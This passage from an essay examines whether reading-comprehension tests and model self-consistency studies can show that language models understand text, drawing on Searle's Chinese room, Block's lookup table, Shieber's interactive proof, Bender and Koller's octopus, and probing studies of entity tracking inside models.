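Strict marking also weakens the bound. The model was instructed to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was correct. A model could therefore reject a right answer because its explanation was loosely worded, even if the model understood the concept. Some of the models' questions may also have had no single right answer.

The 31 percent also combines failures in answering, in marking and in making deliberate errors, which the published figures don't separate. If a model made independent mistakes in 19 percent of its answers and 19 percent of its marks, it would disagree with itself about 31 percent of the time. So the figure doesn't mean that the models misunderstood at least 31 percent of the questions, let alone 62 percent.

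In the paper's own example, a Claude model was asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. It answered that they are third cousins, then disagreed with this answer when marking it. The answer was right, because the two people share great-great-grandparents, so the model's mistake was in the marking.

### Newer models

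In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran 12 related tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means guessing, so 1 minus the score is comparable with incoherence. The models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples, which correspond to incoherence of 0.11 and 0.33. The average of those two figures is 0.22, the same as the 2025 average.

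The match is partly a coincidence, because the concepts, instructions and most of the models were different. The averages also combine very different scores. GPT-5 scored 0.96 on examples and 0.91 on non-examples, while Mistral Large scored −0.44 on non-examples, much worse than guessing. GPT-4o had been the least coherent model in 2025, but it scored almost perfectly on several of the new tests, so its earlier result may have depended heavily on the particular questions.

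This study also has the problem of deliberate errors. On one test, the model had to give a right answer with incomplete reasoning, then say whether the reasoning was incomplete. The average score was −0.08, about the same as guessing. The instructions' example of incomplete reasoning was choosing 11 as the prime among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. But that is enough to rule out the other three numbers, so a model could reasonably judge the reasoning complete. The researchers checked whether responses followed the format instructions, but not whether reasoning that was supposed to be flawed actually was.

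Some of the disagreement is also random. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92.3 percent of each test's runs gave its most common result.

Consistent models can still be wrong. In the same study, the more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified in other models' answers. The study included only ten models, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it.

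### Comparing human and model answers directly

Whether a keystone set is valid depends on how people and models go wrong, so the most direct check is to compare their answers to the same questions. *CogGym* (2026) gave models the tasks from published psychology experiments. For 15 of the experiments, it compared the average answers from the original participants with those from new participants and from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new participants' answers accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the original answers, and Gemini's for 62 percent. The models tended to be too confident, giving more extreme answers where people gave intermediate ones.

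A leading model resembles people a good deal, but less than people resemble one another. This doesn't show that it has misconceptions that no person has, since average answers can differ for many other reasons. By the strict definition, a single such misconception would make a keystone set invalid for models. In practice, though, we accept imperfect exams for people too, and it matters more how often a model that passes then fails at something a person with the same score could do.

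### What the tests leave out

Exams for people mostly skip the skills that every candidate has. Dunietz and colleagues found the same gap in reading tests for machines. They sort questions into four groups, about places, times, causes and motives. If a test asked ten questions about why Marta's dough rose, an examiner using these groups would notice that it covered only causes.

In *Testing AI on Language Comprehension Tasks Reveals Insensitivity to Underlying Meaning* (2024), Dentella and others asked seven models simple questions about short texts made of common constructions. As a group, the models did no better than guessing and often changed their answers, while people did much better. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since the best models of late 2026 did better than human volunteers on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions. But those models still fail on some close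 variants, which is a reason to keep asking easy questions.

Tests can also leave out whole skills. Xiao and colleagues divided comprehension into five skills and tested their four models on each. The table shows averages of their published scores.

| Skill | What the model had to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | Find the one sentence that supports an answer | 93.6% |
| Inferring | Find all the sentences that together support an answer | 37.4% |
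| Connecting | Put missing sentences back in their places | 46.2% |
| Organising | Decide where each subheading belongs | 32.4% |
| Selecting | Pick out the key sentences | 14.5% |

A test made up only of questions whose answers lie in a single sentence of the text would have made these models look like excellent readers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models were far from comprehending texts as experts do, but the main results include no experts' scores, and marking by exact match was harsh. For scientific papers, the "key" sentences were those in the introduction that most resembled sentences in the abstract, and a good reader could easily choose others. Three people checked samples of the items and unanimously judged only 81 percent valid. The tasks and the marking therefore explain part of the drop in scores from locating to the other skills.

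Xiao and colleagues also discarded more than 90 percent of their original question-answering items because a model seemed able to answer them without the passage. For many of these items, the model only had to say "yes" to the question combined with the right answer to be counted as answering correctly, so a model that tended to say yes would have caused them to discard many good questions.

Exam questions can become a different test when researchers adapt them for models. Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *PISA-BENCH*, collected 122 published PISA questions from 2012 and earlier. They wanted to test models on images, so they removed every text-only question, which excludes much of what a reading test normally contains. They also used GPT-4o to rephrase questions and add missing answer options.

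They then estimated the models' scores on the PISA scale with the Rasch model, a standard formula in testing:

> probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The difficulty of each question is estimated from pupils' results, and a model's ability is the value that best fits its right and wrong answers. If a model gets every question right, a higher ability always fits slightly better, so no value fits best. Haller and colleagues therefore capped ability at 3, which corresponds to a score of about 800. GPT-4o reached this limit in reading in English, where American pupils have averaged about 500. Gemma 3 12B also reached it, but the larger Gemma 3 27B scored only 656. Such jumps are likely when the estimate uses very few questions, and PISA has published difficulties for only some of the test questions.

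Haller and colleagues warn against treating these scores as evidence that models match or exceed pupils. Such scores can easily cause confusion. For example, they write that models did worse than human test-takers in mathematics, but their table gives GPT-4o a mathematics score of 576 when tested in English and American pupils between 465 and 493.

More questions would make the estimates steadier, but the formula would still assume that whatever is hard for pupils is hard for models.

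## Whether right answers could ever be enough

Better questions and fairer marking could remove most of the faults described so far. But some philosophers think that even a perfect reading test would not show understanding, because a machine could answer every question about a text correctly without understanding any of it.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle aimed the best-known argument for this view at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, including Lehnert, wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about stories. In an example from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, but it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't say. If he is instead very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, they answer yes. Schank's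 programs gave the same answers because they contained general information about restaurants, known as a script.

Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI claimed that such a program literally understands the story. Searle tested this by imagining that he did the program's work himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions.
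2. They also give him rules in English, which tell him which symbols to pass back when he sees symbols of certain shapes. They call the rules a program and the symbols he passes back answers.
3. The rules become so good that nobody could tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
4. Searle still doesn't understand a word of the stories, or even know that they are about restaurants.
5. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program doesn't make a computer understand the stories either.

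Searle claims that running a program can never be enough by itself for understanding. This claim covers any program, so the improvement in models since 1980 doesn't affect it. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and reports that he understands stories in French less well than in English, and in German less well still, but understands nothing of the Chinese stories.

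The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was not convinced by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he compares the case to Jekyll and Hyde. Everyone agrees that Hyde, the man following the rules, doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll, the process he carries out in his head, may understand it if certain other conditions are met.

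McCarthy identifies a gap in Searle's argument. Searle infers that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him can, but a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a house that isn't airtight can contain an airtight jar. Searle's better reply is that the only reason anyone has given to think the process understands is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. The English speaker in him knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese process only connects one squiggle with another.

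We also have a hard time knowing how far to trust our intuition about the room. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a person working through a model with 13 billion weights by hand, at one operation a second, would need more than 800 years to produce a single token. Most people who imagine the room picture a man with a rule book, and that picture may be a poor guide to a process of that size.

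According to the robot reply, a computer could understand if it were inside a robot with a camera and arms, because its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle points out that this already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he passes back move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Another suggestion is that a program could simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answers that a man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

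Searle admits that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but he thinks we would stop once we learned that a man inside it was following rules. Turing points out that we judge other people by their behavior too. Searle answers that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, rather than how we know that they do.

Searle's critics think that understanding depends only on how a process is organised, and therefore that anything carrying out the right process will understand. Searle thinks it depends on the physical powers of brains, or equivalent powers in something else, much as photosynthesis depends on chemistry. If he is right, neither right answers nor a situation model would be enough for a computer to understand the story, even if the model represented Marta's whole kitchen.

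### Block's stored conversations

Ned Block's argument against relying on behavior leaves open whether a computer could understand. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a team of programmers with a very large grant. They write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A simple machine then uses the list:

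1. The examiner types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The examiner types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything an examiner might type in that hour. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play isn't evidence that he is clever.

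A machine of the same kind could take a reading test. Its table would list every passage, every question about it, and a good human reader's answer to each question. Given the story about Marta and asked where the boots were, the machine would find the entry and print "under the shelf". It wouldn't connect the shelf with the stove, or use anything from this entry to answer the next question.

Block argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He accepts that the machine has this capacity and concludes that the capacity isn't enough for intelligence. He requires only a certain "richness" of processing as well, which might involve general principles for learning and solving problems. The processing doesn't have to resemble human thinking. If we talked and traded with Martians for years, and then found that their minds worked quite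 differently from ours, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

He admits that he can't say much more about what richness is. This doesn't weaken his counterexample, since we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one. But it makes his view hard to apply to a language model, whose processing is much richer than the table's and may still not be rich enough.

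Block and the behaviorists he criticises disagree about whether the way a system produces its answers is part of what we mean by intelligence, though they can agree on every answer the machine would give.

### How large the table would have to be

Block says the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He is answering the objection that nobody could build a machine to handle so many conversations. He estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences of 20 words, with about 10^15 sensible choices for each sentence. That makes 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

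We can make a similar estimate for a reading test. A common estimate of the information in written English, which goes back to Claude Shannon, is about five bits per word. In effect, each extra word multiplies the number of plausible texts by 2^5, or 32. If a passage and a question have *n* words between them, the table needs about

> 2^(5*n*) entries

The story about Marta has 56 words, and "Where were the boots when the dough ran over?" has nine, which makes 65.

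| Words in passage and question | Entries in the table |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10^15 |
| 65 (the story about Marta and one question) | about 10^98 |
| 110 | about 10^166 |
| 160 | about 10^241 |

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) gives several estimates of how many bits the universe could store, including 10^90 and 10^120, which are based on different physical reasoning. Shieber's own argument uses a very generous 10^200. Even that is too small for a table of passages and questions with 160 words. The true size of the table would be larger, because five bits per word is an average for ordinary English and an examiner can choose unusual passages. Leaving out half of the passages would only halve the table.

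Language models are far below these limits. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which isn't enough even for the first row. So a model that answers questions about new passages of ordinary length can't be looking up all the answers.

### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber used the size of the table to work out what passing a conversational test would show. He had to infer a general capacity from a limited number of good conversations, and then infer from that capacity that the system isn't a table. To do this, he used the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which one party keeps challenging another at random until a bluff would almost certainly have failed.

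One of his examples concerns two large networks of points and lines. Peter claims that they have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks Peter which one it came from. Peter can tell if the structures differ, but if they are the same, he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. The chance that he would guess right in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

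Shieber treats conversations in the same way. Suppose a system counts as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If it falls short of this, the probability that it responds sensibly in more than 75 percent of *k* randomly chosen conversations is less than

> e^(−*k*/16)

This is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10^27 for 1,000. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's method relies on the same kind of sampling.

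The table's size limits how long a conversation it could cover. A table covering half of all possible conversations of a given length would exceed 10^200 bits, Shieber's estimate of the universe's storage capacity, at about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if his estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the limit would be only about 800 words. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounted for the need to store answers near enough to arrive in time, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds of conversation. At a more realistic storage density, a table filling a sphere with a one-mile radius would cover less than six seconds.

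The proof works only if the system can't know the questions in advance. Shieber mentions the "cooked demo", in which a presenter asks only what the program can handle. Someone who reads the transcript can't tell that the demonstration was rigged. Scores on published reading tests have the same problem. A table of answers to 10,000 published test items would fit easily on a phone, so the argument that Block's table would be too large to build is no reason to trust a high score on those tests.

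Shieber agrees with Block that a lookup table could in principle pass a test of intelligence without being intelligent. Unlike Block, he thinks such a test only has to work in our universe, not in every conceivable one. His standard seems more sensible for judging an actual model's answers.

### Systems that are small but may not understand

Ruling out a lookup table doesn't show that a system understands the text, because even a small system can rely on shortcuts. The program that found Ilse Brandt in the ferry passage takes only a few lines of code, and it can answer "who" questions about any number of passages it has never stored.

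Block foresaw a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small store of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for keywords and ranked them. Someone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" would get a stock reply about fathers, because "father" ranked above "everybody". People who set out to test ELIZA soon saw through it, but Block points out that a better collection of tricks might fool them for longer. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who also misread sentences and lose interest.

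Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument and that a different one might succeed. His own argument assumes that anything with a general capacity to respond sensibly is intelligent, provided it doesn't need exponentially large storage. Block had already questioned this by imagining a robot that contains a complete description of someone's psychology and uses it to work out what that person would say, then says it. Such a robot could be compact, and Block thought it might simulate the person's thinking without thinking itself. According to Shieber, Block later said that this claim went too far.

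A collection of shortcuts is a more realistic worry than a simulated person. Each shortcut fails in some cases. Matching words fails when the ferry inspector's car appears, and knowing what dough usually does fails when Marta forgets the yeast. A system that still answered correctly after every such change would have to track where the boots are and adjust its answers when someone moves them. It would then be hard to name anything that a reader with a situation model has and the system lacks.

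Real tests stop long before that point, so a system can pass them with shortcuts that have not yet failed. The empirical premise that answering such varied questions requires a representation of the situation is still disputed. Shieber's calculation supports this premise only against the alternative that the system uses a lookup table.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Another objection concerns what a model can learn from its training data. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as the letters on a page, can't learn its meaning. They define meaning as a relation

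> *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, meaning what people use expressions to convey. Each pair in *M* matches an expression with an intent it can convey, and understanding an expression means working out the intent. Bender and Koller argue that text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn *M*, because the intents are about things outside language.

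They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

The octopus does well with small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies the reply's meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it can't connect the words with things.

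A second thought experiment replaces English with the programming language Java. A model trains on a huge amount of Java code but never sees a program's inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that this is unfair, and say that this is their point, since the training data lack what the model would need. They also consider the objection that real collections of code include unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. They reply that a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

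That reply seems too quick. A unit test might check that a function returns 12 when given 3 and 4. A model that learns by predicting text has to predict the 12, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. If the test is new to the model, working out what the function does is a good way to make that prediction.

Ordinary text may carry information about the world in much the same way. Someone with only train timetables could work out roughly where the towns lie relative to one another, because travel times depend on distance. Likewise, recipes and complaints about messy kitchens reflect how dough behaves when it is warm, because their writers had seen it. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning from text. But a reader could not learn from the timetables alone which actual towns the names refer to.

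*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to Piantadosi and Hill (2022) the view that models capture important aspects of meaning because meaning comes from the relations among internal states. On this view, "dough" gets its meaning from how it connects to "yeast", "rise", "bowl" and everything else. The 2025 paper rejects this view, arguing that models learn patterns in what people write about the world, not patterns in the world itself. On its account, a person who says that Paris is the capital of France makes a claim that is true or false depending on the facts about France, while a model only produces the sentence and people interpret it.

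Understanding a story may depend more on grasping its structure than on contact with the particular things in it. Marta is fictional, so no reader has met her, and a reader who pictures her kitchen needs to know how the shelf, the stove and the boots are arranged. Bender and Koller could answer that the reader has seen other shelves and stoves. The two sides disagree on whether relations among a system's representations can be enough for meaning, or whether some of those representations must also connect to things outside language.

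Bender and Koller's argument is harder to apply to the leading models of 2026 than to those of 2020. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models usually give sensible practical advice, but this doesn't refute the argument, because most of these models have learned from more than text. Many can also answer questions about photographs, one of the tasks that Bender and Koller thought a system trained on unconnected text and pictures would fail. Bender and Koller also exempt systems trained on reading comprehension tests, reasoning that the tests show how pieces of text relate in meaning. Models trained on such tests, or on images with captions, are outside the scope of their argument.

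### Whether a model can inherit reference

People often use words for things they have never encountered. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but we can refer to him because we use his name as others before us did, in a chain going back to people who knew him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, credit Cappelen and Dever, and Mandelkern and Linzen, with the reply that models may refer to things this way too.

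Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think it works. They argue that

- words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions
- language models don't have such intentions
- therefore what they produce is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main evidence for the first premise is ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone else sees this and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what she said to be false. If so, her words are about the animal because that is what she intended, even though the other interpretation was sensible.

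Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that speakers sometimes let others determine what their words mean. If Sita overhears someone say "A bat is stuck in the window" and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat it is about, the meaning of her report depends on the first speaker. They think such cases are rare and that a speaker usually has to settle what is meant, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman might be wearing the glasses, and the glasses might belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model produced these sentences with no intention behind them, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

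Answers in a reading test are probably the best case for inherited reference. If the passage is about a cave and the model answers "a bat", it uses the word as the passage does, much as Sita did in her report. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for something like this when they discuss "tall", whose meaning depends on whom we are comparing, and set aside cases where the model relies on the user's prompt. But they also argue more generally that intentions determine which language's conventions apply. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, and a speaker's intention determines which English she is speaking.

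The second premise is more doubtful. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in a window, then answers questions about its wings and suggests turning off the light so it can find its way out. The model has settled on one meaning of "bat" and kept to it, which is much of what an intention does for a speaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the right attitudes, because of how they learn and process information. Their opponents can reply that an intention is whatever state plays this role. The disagreement is about what it takes to have an intention, so more right answers will not settle it.

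Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what models write. Someone who agrees with them could still use a model's summary of a contract, and would have the same practical reasons as anyone else to check whether the model had misread the contract.

### Understanding as an ability

Shieber explains the dispute over tests like Turing's with two comparisons. Some people think intelligence is like a cold. Peter can cough and stay in bed without having a cold, because a cold is caused by a germ he may not have. Others think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has just talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he is only faking his fluency to get a scholarship.

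Several philosophers have treated understanding as an ability, much like fluency. Gilbert Ryle, whom Block quotes, wrote that when we judge a performance intelligent we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", rather than about causes. On this view, giving right answers is an exercise of the ability that understanding consists in, rather than a sign of something further.

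Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives an example about reading aloud that bears on reading tests. A beginner gets a few words right, perhaps by luck or from memory, and the teacher says that he isn't really reading yet. Later he gets most words right, and the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein argues that the change was in how the pupil performed in general, so it makes no sense to ask which word was the first he really read unless we lay down a rule for deciding it. If comprehension is like this, it may be a mistake to ask whether understanding produced any particular right answer.

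The second example is a pupil who learns to continue a series of numbers. He may suddenly feel that he can go on, and a formula may occur to him. Wittgenstein points out that the formula could also occur to someone who couldn't use it, so understanding can't be the same as having the formula in mind. We judge by how the pupil continues the series, but that doesn't guarantee understanding either. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who correctly adds two up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and thinks he has carried on in the same way. Any finite number of right answers fits more than one way of going on, as with the model that was right about 1900 and 2000 but wrong about 2028.

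*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two philosophers who draw different conclusions about language models from Wittgenstein. Mallory uses Wittgenstein's ideas to explain how models can use language coherently without understanding it as people do. O'Connor asks whether models take part in language games, Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities in which words have their use, and concludes that behavior alone can't settle the question. Bender and Koller object to using the slogan "meaning is use" in support of models. They take "use" to mean what people do with language in the world, not how words are distributed in a collection of texts.

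Alison Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, distinguishes understanding why something is so from merely knowing why. A pupil can know from a teacher that the warmth made the dough rise without being able to do anything with this fact. According to Hills, understanding why also requires a set of related abilities. The table applies them to the question of how the boots got dirty.

| Ability | A test on the story about Marta |
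|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Find the missing step in "He lit the stove, so his boots got dirty" |
| Explain in one's own words | Explain the mess to someone who has never baked |
| Get from the cause to the result | Stop when the brother lights the stove, and say what will happen |
| Do the same in a similar case | Say what would have happened if Marta had forgotten the yeast |
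| Get from the result to the cause | Start from dough on the boots, and work back to the fire |
| Do the same in a similar case | Explain why a jar of sourdough starter overflowed on a sunny windowsill |

These abilities involve more than answering one question correctly, but an examiner can test all of them in writing. In practice, Hills's account mostly changes which questions to ask and how to mark them. A pupil who explains the mess well but can't say what difference the yeast makes has only some of the abilities, so on this account, understanding comes in degrees.

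Understanding a text can't strictly require the ability to act on it, for instance by moving the boots before lighting the stove, because a paralysed person can understand a recipe. Block makes a similar point when he says that paralysed people keep the capacity to respond intelligently even if they can't use it. Acting correctly is still good evidence of understanding, and much harder to fake with a stock phrase. The ability to notice one's own mistakes is more plausibly a requirement. A reader who has understood the story should be able to see that "the cat knocked the bowl over" doesn't fit it, even if they suggested it a moment before.

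Block's table is a problem for ability accounts because, if it were large enough, it would pass every test in Hills's list. Someone who holds such an account must either accept that the table understands or add a condition about how the ability works, which concedes Block's main point. But Shieber's calculation makes this choice less urgent, since nobody will ever encounter such a table. For systems that could exist, an ability account and one based on situation models will usually lead to the same verdict. The verdicts would differ for a system that is reliable and flexible in every way we can test but has nothing inside that we can identify as a representation of the story. The dispute is over whether an ability needs a particular kind of inner basis to count as understanding.

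### What researchers believe

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) about controversies in their field (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). The main results come from 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's leading venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of all researchers who met that criterion.

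| Statement | Agreed | Respondents' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power | 51% | 49% |
| A model trained on other data too, such as images, could do so | 67% | – |
| Text-only tests can in principle measure how far a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

For the first result, respondents were judging whether some text-only model *could* understand language, not whether the models of 2022 did. The researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the word as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

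In the United States, 61 percent agreed with the first statement, compared with 31 percent in Europe. Americans made up 58 percent of the respondents but only about 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association, so the overall figure of 51 percent is probably somewhat high for the field as a whole.

The last result is the most relevant to reading tests. Fewer people thought that text-only tests could measure understanding than thought that a text-only model could have it. Michael and colleagues suggest that some respondents believe understanding can be learned from text but not measured with text alone. These beliefs are consistent. For instance, someone who accepts Block's argument may think that a model could learn to understand, but still want to know how it produces its answers before deciding whether it does.

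The survey predates today's leading models, so opinions may have shifted, but philosophers still disagree. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that discoveries about how models work internally make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate patterns in language. They add that these discoveries support this conclusion only in combination with a theory of understanding, and that models differ from people in relying on many mechanisms at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites one such theory, by Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in which understanding is causal knowledge of concepts, and concepts are internal models of things in the world and of oneself.

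Beckmann and Queloz could be right about what goes on inside models even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that models' sentences lack literal meaning. A model might represent the boots under the shelf and use that representation to answer every question about them, without intending anything by its words. This would count as understanding if the right internal organisation is enough, but not if understanding also requires intentions and contact with the world.

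## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can partly check whether it represents the boots under the shelf. They can record every number the model calculates while it processes the story, change some of those numbers and run it again, which an examiner can't do with a pupil. This is useful because, as Block argued, very different processing can produce the same answers.

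*Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes three levels of evidence:

- *behavior*: what the model answers
- *representation*: what information the model's activations encode (activations are the numbers it calculates for each token, layer by layer, as it processes a text)
- *mechanism*: whether the model uses that information to produce its answer.

### Reading an activation and changing it

Here is a shorter story:

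> Marta put her keys in the drawer. While she was out, her brother moved them to the jar.

A model correctly answers that the keys are in the jar. To find out whether its activations encode this, researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that predicts a fact from the activations:

1. They write many similar stories. In half of them the keys end up in the jar, and in the other half in the drawer.
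2. They run the model on each story and record its activations at one layer for one token, such as the last one before the answer.
3. They adjust the probe until it gives a positive score when the keys are in the jar and a negative score when they are in the drawer.
4. They test the probe on new stories.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *w* and adds the results to a constant *b*:

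> score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A real layer has thousands of activations per token, but suppose there are only two, with probe weights of 1 and −2 and a constant of 0. If the story about the keys produces the activations 3 and 1, the score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the probe predicts the jar. The stories need to vary, because if the right place always came last, the probe might only detect which place the story mentioned last.

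In an intervention, researchers change the activations and let the model continue from there. Changing the activations from 3 and 1 to 2.6 and 1.8 moves the score from 1 to −1, which stands for the drawer. If the model then answers "in the drawer", although the brother still moves the keys in the story, the model was using those activations to answer.

A successful probe isn't enough without this second step. A powerful probe might compute the location itself from traces of the story's words, so researchers often keep probes simple and compare their results with those from a model with random weights. The model may also encode information that it never uses. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found an example in texts where someone puts objects into numbered boxes, moves them or removes them. After an instruction such as "Remove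 the jar from Box 2", a probe could detect from the activations for the box number that the jar was gone. But when the researchers erased this signal, the model still left the jar out of its answer. When they erased a similar signal from the activations for the word "jar", the model included the jar in its answer again.

### Tracking changes in a situation

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) found early evidence that models represent situations. Their paper, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, was partly a reply to Bender and Koller. They took BART and T5, which had learned from text alone, and trained them further on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and on transcripts from a text game in which a player finds and uses objects. They then trained linear probes to predict the final state of each beaker or object.

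| | Single beakers right | All beakers right | Single game objects right | Whole game state right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a model with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The probe's 75.5 percent accuracy on single beakers is only 12.8 points higher than the accuracy from assuming that nothing changed, which is 62.7 percent. The results for whole sets of beakers are better evidence, although the probe got most sets wrong.

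Li and colleagues also altered T5's activations. They took two texts that began with the same description of the beakers, one ending with the first beaker being emptied and the other with the second. They inserted the second text's activations for the description of the second beaker into the activations from the first text. Neither text said that both beakers were empty, but 75.4 percent of the instructions that T5 then generated made sense if both were empty. With the unmixed activations from each text, the figures were 37.9 and 29.1 percent. So T5 used at least some of the information that the probe had found.

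BART and T5 process a whole text at once, so their activations for a beaker's first description can reflect what happens to the beaker later. Most current models process text from left to right, so their activations for a word can reflect only that word and what came before it. Such a model might update a record of the situation throughout the text, or it might collect the relevant information only after it reaches the question.

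Tang and colleagues found evidence for the second method. Each of their texts ended with words such as "Box 1 contains the", and they probed the activations for the last word. In CodeLlama 13B, the main model in the study, probes that predicted which box each object was in were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box named at the end of the text were right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The first task is harder because it has more possible answers, but they also found no up-to-date records of single boxes earlier in the text.

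Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, reached a similar conclusion with four models of 3 to 12 billion weights. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then R and S swap contents. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the first mention of the sock, and the models combined it with information about the swap mainly when they answered. If the models had updated their record when the swap happened, the information about the sock should have reached the answer through the activations for Box R.

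Oh and Demberg also identified the attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that contributed most to this task. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. With only 38 of its 672 heads working normally, the model was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads gave 34 percent, close to the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing among three objects.

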